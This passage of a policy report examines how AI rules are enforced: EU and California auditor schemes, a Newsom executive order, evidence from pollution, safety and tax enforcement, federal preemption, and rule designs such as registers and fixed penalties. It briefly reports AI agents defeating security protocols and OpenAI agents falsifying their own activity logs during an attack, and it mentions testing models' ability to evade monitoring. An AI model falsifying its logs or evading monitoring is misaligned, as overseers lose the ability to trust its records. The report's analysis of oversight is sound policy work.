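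The AI Act also uses notified bodies but gives them much less work. A company that supplies hiring software will assess its own product against the Act's requirements, keep the technical file and sign a declaration. The Act mainly requires outside assessment for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the provider has not fully applied official standards, and for AI inside products that already need a certificate. An AI system in a medical device will often go to the same notified bodies that are already working through the backlog of medical devices.

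Self-assessment protects the EU from a second backlog. But after December 2027, a hiring tool in Paris will face detailed legal requirements without a compulsory outside audit, while one in New York faces a crude audit and few other requirements. Only a national market surveillance authority will be able to find out whether the declaration for the Paris tool is true, and many countries were slow to appoint these authorities.

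### California's two laws

California tried several times to require AI audits before it regulated auditors. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), lists bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, including SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots. By July 2026, no such requirement had become law. Business groups opposing one bill had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common standards and enough people for complex audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how.

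California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits and independent verification on 9 September 2026. Both make the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology and personnel departments, responsible for the work they call for. Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit.

The first law, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its methods. The agency does not assess the auditor's skill before issuing a registration number.

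The auditor must follow rules on independence. It may not audit its own work or a company in which it has an interest that would impair its judgement. Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and it may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, auditors can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, so the prospect of a well-paid post can still affect what they write.

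The company receives a signed report that describes any deficiencies and any evidence the auditor could not obtain. The auditor must keep its records for ten years, but AB 1405 does not require it to send the report to the state. If someone complains about an auditor, the agency may investigate. It can remove a violator from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem, and it can refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

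The second law creates a smaller group of auditors with proven expertise. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the act, calls them independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them on grounds such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. An applicant must show that its staff have enough technical skill to assess an AI model's risks, and must propose the tests it would use. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

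A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. Each year it reports to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes in its governance. The report does not have to include findings about individual companies.

| | Local Law 144 | Gujarat experiment | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
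| Who admits auditors | Nobody | Pollution board | Government Operations Agency, without a test of skill | Government Operations Agency, after assessing expertise |
| Who chooses the auditor | Employer | Lottery | Audited company | Audited company |
| Who pays | Employer | Central pool | Audited company | Audited company |
| Who repeats the auditor's work | Nobody routinely | Staff of engineering colleges | Nobody routinely; agency may investigate complaints | Nobody routinely |
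| Who must receive the findings | Public, in summary | Pollution board | Audited company | No one specified |
| Who can remove an auditor | Nobody | Pollution board | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |

California's laws contain none of the changes in the Gujarat package. They rely instead on screening, declarations of independence and the threat of removal, all of which Gujarat already had in some form when its auditors were reporting 7 percent and the true figure was 59 percent. The Government Operations Agency could go further without a new statute, because AB 1405 lets it adopt additional professional standards on independence. For example, it might require companies to change auditors every few years. It would probably need new legislation to take over choosing and paying auditors.

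In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor can demand the materials it needs, the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary. The developer still selects the auditor, but a negative finding at least reaches the Attorney General, who can sue, whereas a developer in California may be able to keep such a finding private.

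### What the state must staff

The Government Operations Agency expected a register to cost far more than a website with a payment form. The Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *AB 1405* (2025), reported the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. The money would pay for software, data management, staff to run the programme and others to handle complaints and coordinate enforcement.

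AB 1405 allows fees to cover the reasonable cost of the programme. If only 11 firms registered, the same number as had published New York audits, each would have to pay about $455,000 to cover the estimated $5 million, which is more than a small auditor could afford. With 100 firms, the fee would be $50,000. The estimate predates the final text and may be too high, but the state will probably have to subsidise the register in its early years or run it with fewer people. Complaint handling would be the easiest part to cut, even though it is the only part that would reveal a bad auditor.

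Designating verification organisations takes less clerical work and more expertise. The agency has to decide whether an applicant's proposed tests are any good, including tests of things like a model's ability to evade monitoring. An earlier version of SB 813 gave this task to a new seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The legislature dropped the commission, so the agency's staff will have to make these decisions with whatever advice they get from the working groups. Some of that advice will come from engineers who work for companies the new organisations would assess.

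The number of applicants should be small, and a few well-qualified officials could examine five or ten organisations thoroughly. But the agency, like the European authorities that approved device certifiers, could become a bottleneck for everybody else, or avoid this by approving applicants too quickly.

### The September order and the November proposals

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had defeated security protocols and hacked other companies. It directs the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to open the register by 1 December 2027, thirteen months early. It provides no extra money. The ban on unregistered auditors still takes effect on 1 January 2029 because the legislature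 set that date, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

The order also asked the agency to study whether the state should station verification organisations inside large developers' offices, have them check the safety documents that developers already file, and require a tested "kill switch" for frontier models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under these proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies, and independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

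These are recommendations, and most would need a legislative vote. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to pursue them and whether to keep the order's deadlines. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has long worked on how to design private regulation under public supervision.

State standards would give auditors firmer criteria to check against than the promises that SB 53 lets developers write for themselves. But the proposals would require many specialists in a profession that barely exists. Resident teams of four at each of five to eight large developers would require 20 to 32 specialists, plus more to cover leave and turnover. The state would need others to write the standards and to decide, perhaps within hours, whether a verifier's warning justified shutting a model down.

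Ziosi argues that California has to strengthen its assessment ecosystem, and the order of steps matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for listing third-party audits alongside other duties as if all could start at once, without stating the prerequisites for audits. California has at least begun with the auditors. But if the legislature made verification compulsory in 2027, the agency might have only months of experience in judging who was fit to do it.

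### Capture and liability protection

An auditor is captured when it serves the company it is supposed to check. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Under SB 813, evaluators would still do so, but with a state designation. Critics of private verification worry that organisations will compete for a few rich clients by being agreeable. With only five to eight large developers, a verifier that lost one client could lose a fifth of its possible market.

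SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove this pressure. The plants in Gujarat needed no such clause in their contracts, because they could hire a different auditor the following year. Supporters can reply that a verifier has a reputation to protect and that the state can drop it for misconduct, but reputation is a slow remedy. Women with defective implants were still in court over the certifier's responsibility more than a decade after the scandal broke. The threat of removal depends on the agency's ability to notice bad assessments, and the agency will not routinely receive the assessments.

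Without outside audits, there may be no check on developers at all. California's disaster agency has few people who could test a frontier model. Outside specialists can publish uncomfortable findings even when they need a developer's permission, as METR and Redwood Research did about OpenAI within agreed limits. Neither of California's laws gives auditors a right of access to a company's models or records, so developers can still set such limits, but a registered auditor must disclose the gaps in its report.

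Paying verifiers from a central fund would address the conflict of interest more directly. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the AI developer Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Assigning verifiers at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because there may be only three or four qualified organisations and each would need months to learn a developer's systems. It could still work if each assignment lasted several years, because the most important safeguard is that a company cannot dismiss a verifier for being strict.

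The dispute over liability was about what a company should get in return for volunteering to have its AI models certified. In an early version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify models. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could have rebutted the presumption with evidence, but the company would have held most of that evidence.

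The argument for this protection is that developers need an incentive to join a voluntary scheme. An assessment costs money, exposes secrets and creates a written record of a model's faults that a plaintiff's lawyer could use. Without some protection, only the most careful developers might volunteer. The presumption might also have changed fewer verdicts than its critics feared, because a person who sues for negligence already has to prove a lack of care.

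The protection is dangerous because companies can choose their own certifier. A certificate that helps defeat lawsuits is worth far more than one that only improves a company's image, so developers would pay more for it and have more reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. Lawsuits are also one of the few checks on developers that do not depend on the size of a state agency. If lax certificates weakened that check, the state would need more staff to supervise the certifiers, and California had not provided for that.

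The legislature removed the presumption, so under the final SB 813 a court may treat an audit done to the identified standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A thorough audit can therefore help a careful developer, while an injured person can challenge a superficial audit by asking who chose the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see and how much the company paid. A California Senate press release describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible. Few developers seem likely to seek an assessment for so modest a benefit unless insurers or large customers begin to ask for one or the legislature makes it compulsory.

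## Whether staff shortage is what holds enforcement back

Agencies that enforce a rule weakly often blame a lack of staff or money. New York City's consumer department gave limited resources as its reason for waiting for complaints about hiring software, and EPA gave its budget as its reason for no longer checking states' water records. Applied to AI rules in general, this explanation is an argument with three premises:

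1. An AI rule changes what companies do only if somebody checks whether they comply.
2. Checking takes skilled people, and the enforcing agencies have too few of them.
3. The other obstacles are smaller, so an agency with enough skilled people would enforce the rule well.

If all three are true, a shortage of staff is what holds enforcement back. People who argue this often refer to "capacity" instead of staff, which makes the claim too easy to defend. Capacity also includes legal powers and data systems, so an agency that cannot demand a company's records lacks capacity by definition, even if it has enough staff. The argument is worth testing only if it is about staff and the money to hire them.

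The first premise is roughly right. Some employers stopped using hiring software before New York City had enforced anything, but only about 5 percent of the employers that the Cornell students searched had posted an audit. The second premise is right about staff numbers for laws that cover thousands of deployers, and about staff skill for laws that cover a few frontier developers. The third premise ranks enforcement capacity against legal powers, which the available review does not do. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) reviewed 409 laws, policies and proposals on misinformation and related harms in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, and concluded that such rules depend on both.

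### What extra inspections achieved

The most direct way to test the third premise is to increase inspections and see whether companies comply. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) did this with the pollution board in Gujarat, the Indian state where they also ran their experiment on private auditors. The board had strong legal powers but too few qualified inspectors to visit plants as often as the rules required.

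J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the design. From 960 highly polluting plants in three districts, the researchers randomly chose 481 for extra inspections and left 479 under the usual regime. The experiment paid for enough inspections to bring the first group up to the legal minimum. Each plant was certain of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 0.66 chance of another in each later quarter, which makes

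1 + 3 × 0.66 ≈ 3 visits a year

An engineer and a scientist from the board made each visit. The researchers assigned the extra visits at random, so the board could not choose where to make them.

Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. According to a 2014 working-paper version, the board cited plants in the first group for violations more than twice as often, but it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit, or to impose a costly penalty. Average emissions did not fall significantly.

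The economists attribute the weak effect to poor targeting of the added inspections. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In their model, visits the board chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. If 100 of the board's chosen visits remove 300 units of pollution, adding 100 random visits removes about 100 more, so doubling inspections increases the reduction by only about a third.

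This is weaker evidence against hiring than it first appears, because the board could not direct the extra inspectors in the experiment, whereas an agency normally decides where to send the people it hires. But the board was already sending its own inspectors to the plants it suspected most, so further visits would have gone to less promising targets. Its information was also poor. Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring of pollution would reduce emissions. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, their account for general readers in Microeconomic Insights, adds that the regulator had few tools. Closing a factory is too drastic a response to a moderate violation, and a citation that leads to no penalty has little effect on the owner.

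Random inspections worked much better in California. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces it had not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. Inspectors seldom visited the comparison workplaces, whereas in Gujarat the experiment mostly added second and third visits. Employers under a hiring law have also rarely or never been inspected, so the first few hundred checks might achieve more than Gujarat's did, though a biased ranking is harder to detect on a visit than a safety hazard such as an unguarded saw, which an inspector can see and order the employer to fix.

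The clearest evidence that hiring more staff helps enforcement comes from taxation. Indonesia moved the largest firms in each region into special tax offices with many more officials per firm. In *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (2021), Chatib Basri, Mayara Felix, Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken found that revenue from those firms more than doubled over six years. The special offices may have differed from ordinary ones in other ways, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss. The extra staff were effective because the law had already settled whom to check and what to ask for. Officials knew which firms they were responsible for, received returns from them and could demand their accounts.

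### Unclear coverage and closed records

New York City's hiring law leaves both of those matters open. The hypothetical city agency would need about 48 people to establish which of the 19,000 employers without a posted audit owed one. It would need two people if a legislature replaced the test of how much weight a score carries with one that an official could apply in ten minutes. The staff shortage therefore mostly comes from the law's definition. California's incident rule is a clearer example. State officials treated the Hugging Face break-in as outside the rule, so extra staff would have had no report to review.

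Courts can also strike down a rule that is too vague. Abbas and colleagues' dataset includes 34 measures that governments had repealed or withdrawn or that judges had invalidated. One was an Indian rule that let a government unit identify "fake, false or misleading" online statements about the government's business. The Bombay High Court struck it down in 2024, partly because it found those words too vague.

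Staffing can matter even when rules are unclear, because good lawyers can clarify them by publishing guidance and bringing test cases if their agency has the power to interpret the rules. New York City's department had that power and used it to narrow the law's coverage. Cal OES can explain what counts as an incident under California's law, but it cannot remove the requirement of actual harm from three of the four categories.

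Access to evidence is a separate obstacle. State attorneys general already have some power to demand documents. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reports that a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The offices that receive safety filings are often in a weaker position. Cal OES, for example, has no express power to question a developer about its report, so ten newly hired engineers would still be reading the same short statement. If it gained that power without hiring engineers, it would receive logs that few of its staff could interpret. Since either change alone would show little benefit, a staff shortage can seem less important than it is.

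### What Europe's privacy regulators did with more money

The enforcers of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have faced few of these legal gaps. Since May 2018, national data protection authorities have been able to enter companies' premises, fine them up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover and order them to hand over information about their use of personal data. According to the European Commission, the authorities' combined staff also grew by 42 percent and their budgets by 49 percent between 2016 and 2019.

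Fines rose much faster. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €159 million in the year to January 2021, nearly €1.1 billion in the following year and €1.78 billion in the year to January 2024. The total was about €1.2 billion in each of the next two years. A few decisions largely determine these totals. By November 2023 the authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion, and Ireland, where Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters, had imposed about €2.8 billion of that.

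The Irish authority's budget grew from about €17 million in 2020 to about €26 million in 2023. In December 2020 it fined Twitter €450,000, its first fine on a large technology company. In 2023 its fines totalled about €1.55 billion. A budget increase of roughly half does not explain such a jump. The length of inquiries explains some of it, since they take years. The one into WhatsApp ran from December 2018 to September 2021.

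Pressure from other regulators explains more than staff shortage does. When national authorities disagree about a case that crosses borders, a board of all of them can overrule the one in charge. Ireland's regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. The board objected, and the fine became €225 million. In 2023 the Irish regulator proposed to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States but not to fine it. The board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

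In both cases the investigators, evidence and law stayed the same, and only the final decision-makers changed. The Irish regulator may not have been afraid to fine Meta, since it argued that a fine on top of the order would be disproportionate. But more investigators in Dublin would not have changed that view. Imposing a fine also doesn't end the matter, since companies have appealed most of the largest fines and Ireland has collected only a small fraction of the total.

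Staff matter more for ordinary cases. Europe's authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year. Many of their officials told the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, for a 2024 report, that complaints crowded out investigations they would have started themselves. The campaign group noyb, which files many complaints, calculated from official statistics that about 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. More officials would presumably resolve more complaints, though many complaints do not deserve a fine.

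Lack of will in AI enforcement is harder to isolate. The best American evidence of it is New York City's failure to use a workbook and technical advisers it already had. Officials can also be willing to enforce a law before they have the staff to do so. New York's Attorney General announced a team for the RAISE Act before the Act took effect, and StateScoop reports that she had earlier joined a bipartisan coalition against federal limits on state AI safeguards.

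### Washington against the states

An agency can have the staff, powers and will to enforce a law and still see that law overturned. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it told the US attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest the states' AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The order did not itself cancel any state law, and Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to do so.

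The first target was Colorado's law on high-risk AI, which legislators had already postponed to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) describes this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law.

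No court decided the question. On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) gives its effective date as January 2027. EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit was only one cause of the change, since legislators were already divided over the original law. The state's Attorney General, Philip Weiser, also had doubts about that law, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested that he might choose not to enforce it. Hiring more investigators for his office would not have solved this, because they would have had no law to enforce.

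Elsewhere the conflict has had less effect so far. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to displace state law. On 29 November 2026 Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the commission's theory, or in a case brought by the task force, as something to watch for. California had meanwhile sued OpenAI under older state laws. The immediate effect on other states is that their lawyers must spend time preparing to defend their AI laws instead of enforcing them.

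Congress has clearer authority to override the states. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would limit state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft also included federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and independent verification. The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

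The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover, but it would not necessarily weaken enforcement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without mentioning injury, so the bill might cover events that California's law misses. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The largest developers would have to give a licensed verifier access to unredacted records at any time, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue. But a new federal office would have to write the detailed rules within 180 days and license the verifiers, so the staffing problem would shift from the states to the federal government.

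Trahan proposed in November that state laws more protective than the federal law should remain in force. Someone would then have to decide which state laws qualify. The proposal may have better prospects in the House once Democrats take control in January.

The enforcers themselves have put legal authority first. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders in September. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) highlights their demands that Congress leave state AI regulation in place and give states full authority to enforce federal AI rules. This is only modest evidence about what they lack most, since Congress does not normally pay for their staff.

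### Fewer rules or larger agencies

People who agree that agencies are short of staff draw opposite conclusions from the shortage. A Cato Institute paper on the costs of state and local AI regulation argues for restraint. It points out that governments often lack technical talent, and says legislators should identify and address gaps in capacity before they create a new regime. It says they should also count the products that never reach the market because of a rule.

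The case is stronger because an unenforced rule in effect taxes the firms that obey it and helps their competitors. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and 5 percent of the invented city's 20,000 employers buy one. Those 1,000 employers spend $20 million a year, while the other 19,000 pay nothing and run little risk. A new duty also takes officials away from older duties they could enforce. General laws already cover some of the same conduct, as California's suit against OpenAI illustrates.

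Cato's alternative needs skilled officials too. Cato recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under relaxed rules while officials watch for problems. The officials have to understand the product well enough to notice those problems. General consumer law also tends to apply after harm has been done, which is a serious weakness if the harm might be catastrophic.

One argument for funding agencies is that it would cost the largest companies little. Twenty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year. Split among five developers, that is $1.6 million each, about 0.3 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could qualify. Experience in Indonesia's tax offices suggests that concentrating officials on a few large firms can bring large returns. Legislatures that wait for an agency to be ready before imposing a duty may also wait forever, because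 they seldom fund inspectors to enforce a duty that does not exist. New York created its frontier-model office only after passing a law for it to administer.

Each side is right about a different kind of rule. When a law covers thousands of deployers and outsiders cannot see violations, extra money is likely to produce the same result as in Gujarat, and a narrower rule would do more good. When a law covers only a handful of frontier developers, the agency knows whom to watch and can charge them for the oversight, so a lack of specialists is a poor reason not to regulate them.

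### What binds first

The table ranks the obstacles by how much fixing each one alone would improve results. The rankings for AI rules are judgements based on a short record, since no American state has yet enforced a frontier AI law for a full year.

| Kind of rule | Binds first | Binds next |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audits and notices owed by thousands of employers | Definition of who is covered | Staff |
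| Safety frameworks that a few developers write themselves | Definition: vague promises are hard to break | Access to internal records |
| Incident reports from developers | Definition of an incident | Access to logs, with staff who can read them |
| Expert review of a developer's risk assessments | Skilled staff and access together | Will to act on a bad finding |
| Routine inspections with a fixed deadline, as in nursing homes | Staff | Will |
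| Large penalties against powerful companies, as under the GDPR | Will | Lawyers and time for appeals |

Conflict between governments comes ahead of all of these where it removes the law, as it helped to do in Colorado.

The second column matters most for hiring laws. A clear definition would let New York City identify violators easily, and it might then find thousands of them. An agency that can see 100 cases a year through to a penalty would run short of staff almost immediately.

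## Rules that demand less of the enforcing agency

A legislature that expects to fund only five inspectors can still write a rule that those five can enforce. It can make violations easier to see, put the burden of proof on the company, fix the penalty in advance, or let people outside the agency bring cases. Several of the nine designs below come from pollution control, workplace safety and privacy law, which have a much longer record than AI law.

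### Registration and approval before use

Most of the work of enforcing the hypothetical city's hiring law comes from employers that have posted nothing, because the agency has to find out whether each of them owed an audit. A register would remove much of that work. Suppose the city required all 20,000 employers to file a one-page statement each year on whether and how they use screening software. An employer that didn't file would be breaking a rule, whatever software it used. Reading the statements at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours. If 6,000 employers failed to file and each reminder took 15 minutes, the reminders would add 1,500 hours. The agency would need about 1.6 people for this work, compared with about 48 to establish coverage case by case.

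Penalties for failing to register are also easy to calculate. California fines data brokers, which sell personal information, $200 for each day they fail to register. In 2025 the state's privacy agency sought $46,000 from the broker National Public Data for registering 230 days late. The agency had to show that the company was a data broker and count how many days late it registered.

New York's RAISE Act applies this design to frontier developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement must include contact details and, for closely held companies,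 the owners. The office in the Department of Financial Services decides what the form must contain and, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, can make rules, so it could also ask for information that outsiders cannot see, such as how much computing each training run used.

AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) lists a daily penalty for not filing that adds up to $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of any company required to file the statement. The ban on operating without a statement is a more serious threat, but an attempt to shut down a major model would almost certainly end up in court.

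A register does not stop a company from lying on the form, and it misses companies that the agency doesn't know about. Virginia's water officials look through food permits to find such companies. The agency also has to spend some of the time a register saves on checking a sample of the answers.

Approval before sale demands much more of an agency, because an official has to judge the product. If 2,000 of the city's employers used screening software and each needed a 40-hour review first, five staff could approve 200 a year, and the last employer in the queue would wait ten years. Such a queue would hurt a start-up with one product far more than an established vendor with other income. The EU's AI Act mostly avoids the queue. From December 2027, suppliers of hiring software will have to enter it in an EU database before putting it on the market, but they will assess it themselves.

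### Duties on a few upstream companies

The city could also shift the duty from employers to the companies that sell the software. If 50 vendors supplied all the employers, a 40-hour review of each vendor would take 2,000 hours, or 1.25 people. Reviewing every employer would take 500 people. Vendors could also report who their customers are, which would give the agency the list of covered employers it lacks.

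Tax research offers good evidence for that second use. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) used random audits of Danish taxpayers to measure evasion. It was close to zero on income that employers and banks had reported to the government, but around 40 percent on self-reported income. A vendor, like a bank, has little to gain from hiding a customer's violation, though it might do so to keep the customer.

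A duty on the vendor works badly when the harm depends on how the customer uses the product. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 100 men and 100 women, and the top 100 applicants include 52 men and 48 women. An employer that interviews all 100 has an impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) of 48 / 52 = 0.92. If the top ten include seven men and three women, an employer that interviews only those ten has a ratio of 0.43. The vendor can test the ranking, but it may never learn how many of the top-ranked applicants each employer interviewed.

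SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models all place duties on the model's developer. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) suggests that technical progress may push many more models above California's computing threshold, which would increase the state's work. The threshold can also miss capable models if developers learn to achieve the same results with less computing.

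Fixed compliance costs also weigh most on small vendors. If compliance costs $400,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers can recover it by charging each one $400, while a vendor with five customers has to charge each one $80,000. California responded with its revenue threshold. According to the California Assembly analysis, late amendments limited the safety framework requirement to large developers and required a simpler transparency report from smaller ones.

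### Automatic measurement and fixed penalties

The US Acid Rain Program comes closest to a rule that enforces itself. Congress created it in 1990 to limit total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. *The U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Napolitano, Schreifels and colleagues, 2007) describes how EPA issues allowances to emit, which companies can trade or save. Each plant measures its emissions hourly and reports them every quarter. After the year ends, EPA compares the plant's emissions with the allowances in its account. A plant that falls short automatically owes a fixed, non-negotiable penalty for each excess ton ($3,152 in 2006) and also gives up one allowance per excess ton.

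EPA ran the whole programme, which covered about 3,550 generating units, with fewer than 50 employees. Each person covered about 71 units, compared with 23 water systems per funded post in Virginia. Most staff certified and audited the monitoring equipment and data or helped companies comply. Processing trades in millions of allowances took less than one full-time employee's work. Annual compliance averaged over 99 percent.

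Napolitano and colleagues worked for EPA, but outside researchers reached a similar conclusion about the programme's early period. Burtraw and Swift (1996) found virtually 100 percent compliance without enforcement action. EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) reported that every facility held enough allowances in 2022.

In the deterrence formula, p is close to one, so the penalty only has to exceed what a plant saves by violating. Making a typical trade cost 50 cents, less than 0.1 percent of an allowance's price, so the price must have been above $500. Buying a missing allowance in time was much cheaper than paying the $3,152 penalty and then surrendering an allowance anyway. The compliance rate shows that plants held enough allowances, which a dirty plant could simply buy. But total emissions also fell by more than 40 percent by the end of 2006, partly because competition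 among railways made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

The programme penalises plants for missing readings, and the penalties grow as the gaps continue. The less exact methods it allows for some plants are designed to overestimate emissions. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, auditors leave out applicants whose race or sex they do not know. Counting those applicants in the way least favourable to the tool would encourage employers to collect better data, but it could also make a fair tool look biased if many applicants declined to answer.

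Congress also protected the programme against delay. If the rules had been late, every plant would have had to meet its own emission limit without trading, so companies had a reason to want the rules on time. The EU, by contrast, postponed the duties for high-risk AI when the technical standards were late, which rewarded companies that benefited from delay.

The design was less successful where Congress made it complicated. Companies sued over the formulas for distributing allowances in the second phase. The first phase covered only some plants, so the law needed an elaborate provision to stop companies from moving generation to the others. AI laws with size thresholds can create a similar incentive to move work to entities below the threshold. SB 53 addresses the simplest form of this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

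AI rules can adopt fixed penalties where compliance means meeting a deadline, as the RAISE Act does with its $1,000 a day. One person could track whether eight developers had filed their quarterly summaries. But no instrument can measure catastrophic risk as monitors measure tons of sulphur dioxide. AI agents can also falsify the records used to monitor them, as OpenAI's agents did with parts of their own activity logs during the Hugging Face attack. A state that based penalties on such logs would need specialists to protect and check them, as EPA needed people to audit its monitors.

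### Publicity about violators

An agency that can prove only a few cases can try to make each one influence more companies. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) extended to all its regions a policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever a penalty exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Companies fined just above the cut-off are much like those fined just below it except for the publicity, so the policy created something close to an experiment on the effect of publicity.

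*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that violations fell by 73 percent at other companies within about three miles. A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. The hypothetical city agency completes only 200 reviews a year, so one press release that worked as well as OSHA's would do more for compliance than a year of reviews. Even if the case behind the release took an investigator and a lawyer six months each, it would still improve compliance far more than the same staff time spent on reviews.

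Publicity would probably have a smaller effect under a hiring law. OSHA's press releases improved safety where unions were strong but not where they were weak, and Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. Job applicants have no union and rarely know one another. Publicity might work better on frontier developers, whose researchers are hard to replace and can easily find other jobs.

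Publicity can also punish a company before anyone has proved a violation. OSHA's press releases announce proposed penalties that the employer can still contest, and newspapers may not report a successful challenge. No tribunal has ruled on the potential problems that New York State's auditors found in employers' hiring audits. If the city had named the employers, it might have harmed some that had done nothing wrong.

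California could make more use of publicity to enforce its AI rules. Its Attorney General can announce a lawsuit, as he did against OpenAI, but the state's yearly incident summaries will leave out companies' names. New York's public list of registered developers will at least let reporters ask why a company is missing from it.

### Targeted inspection

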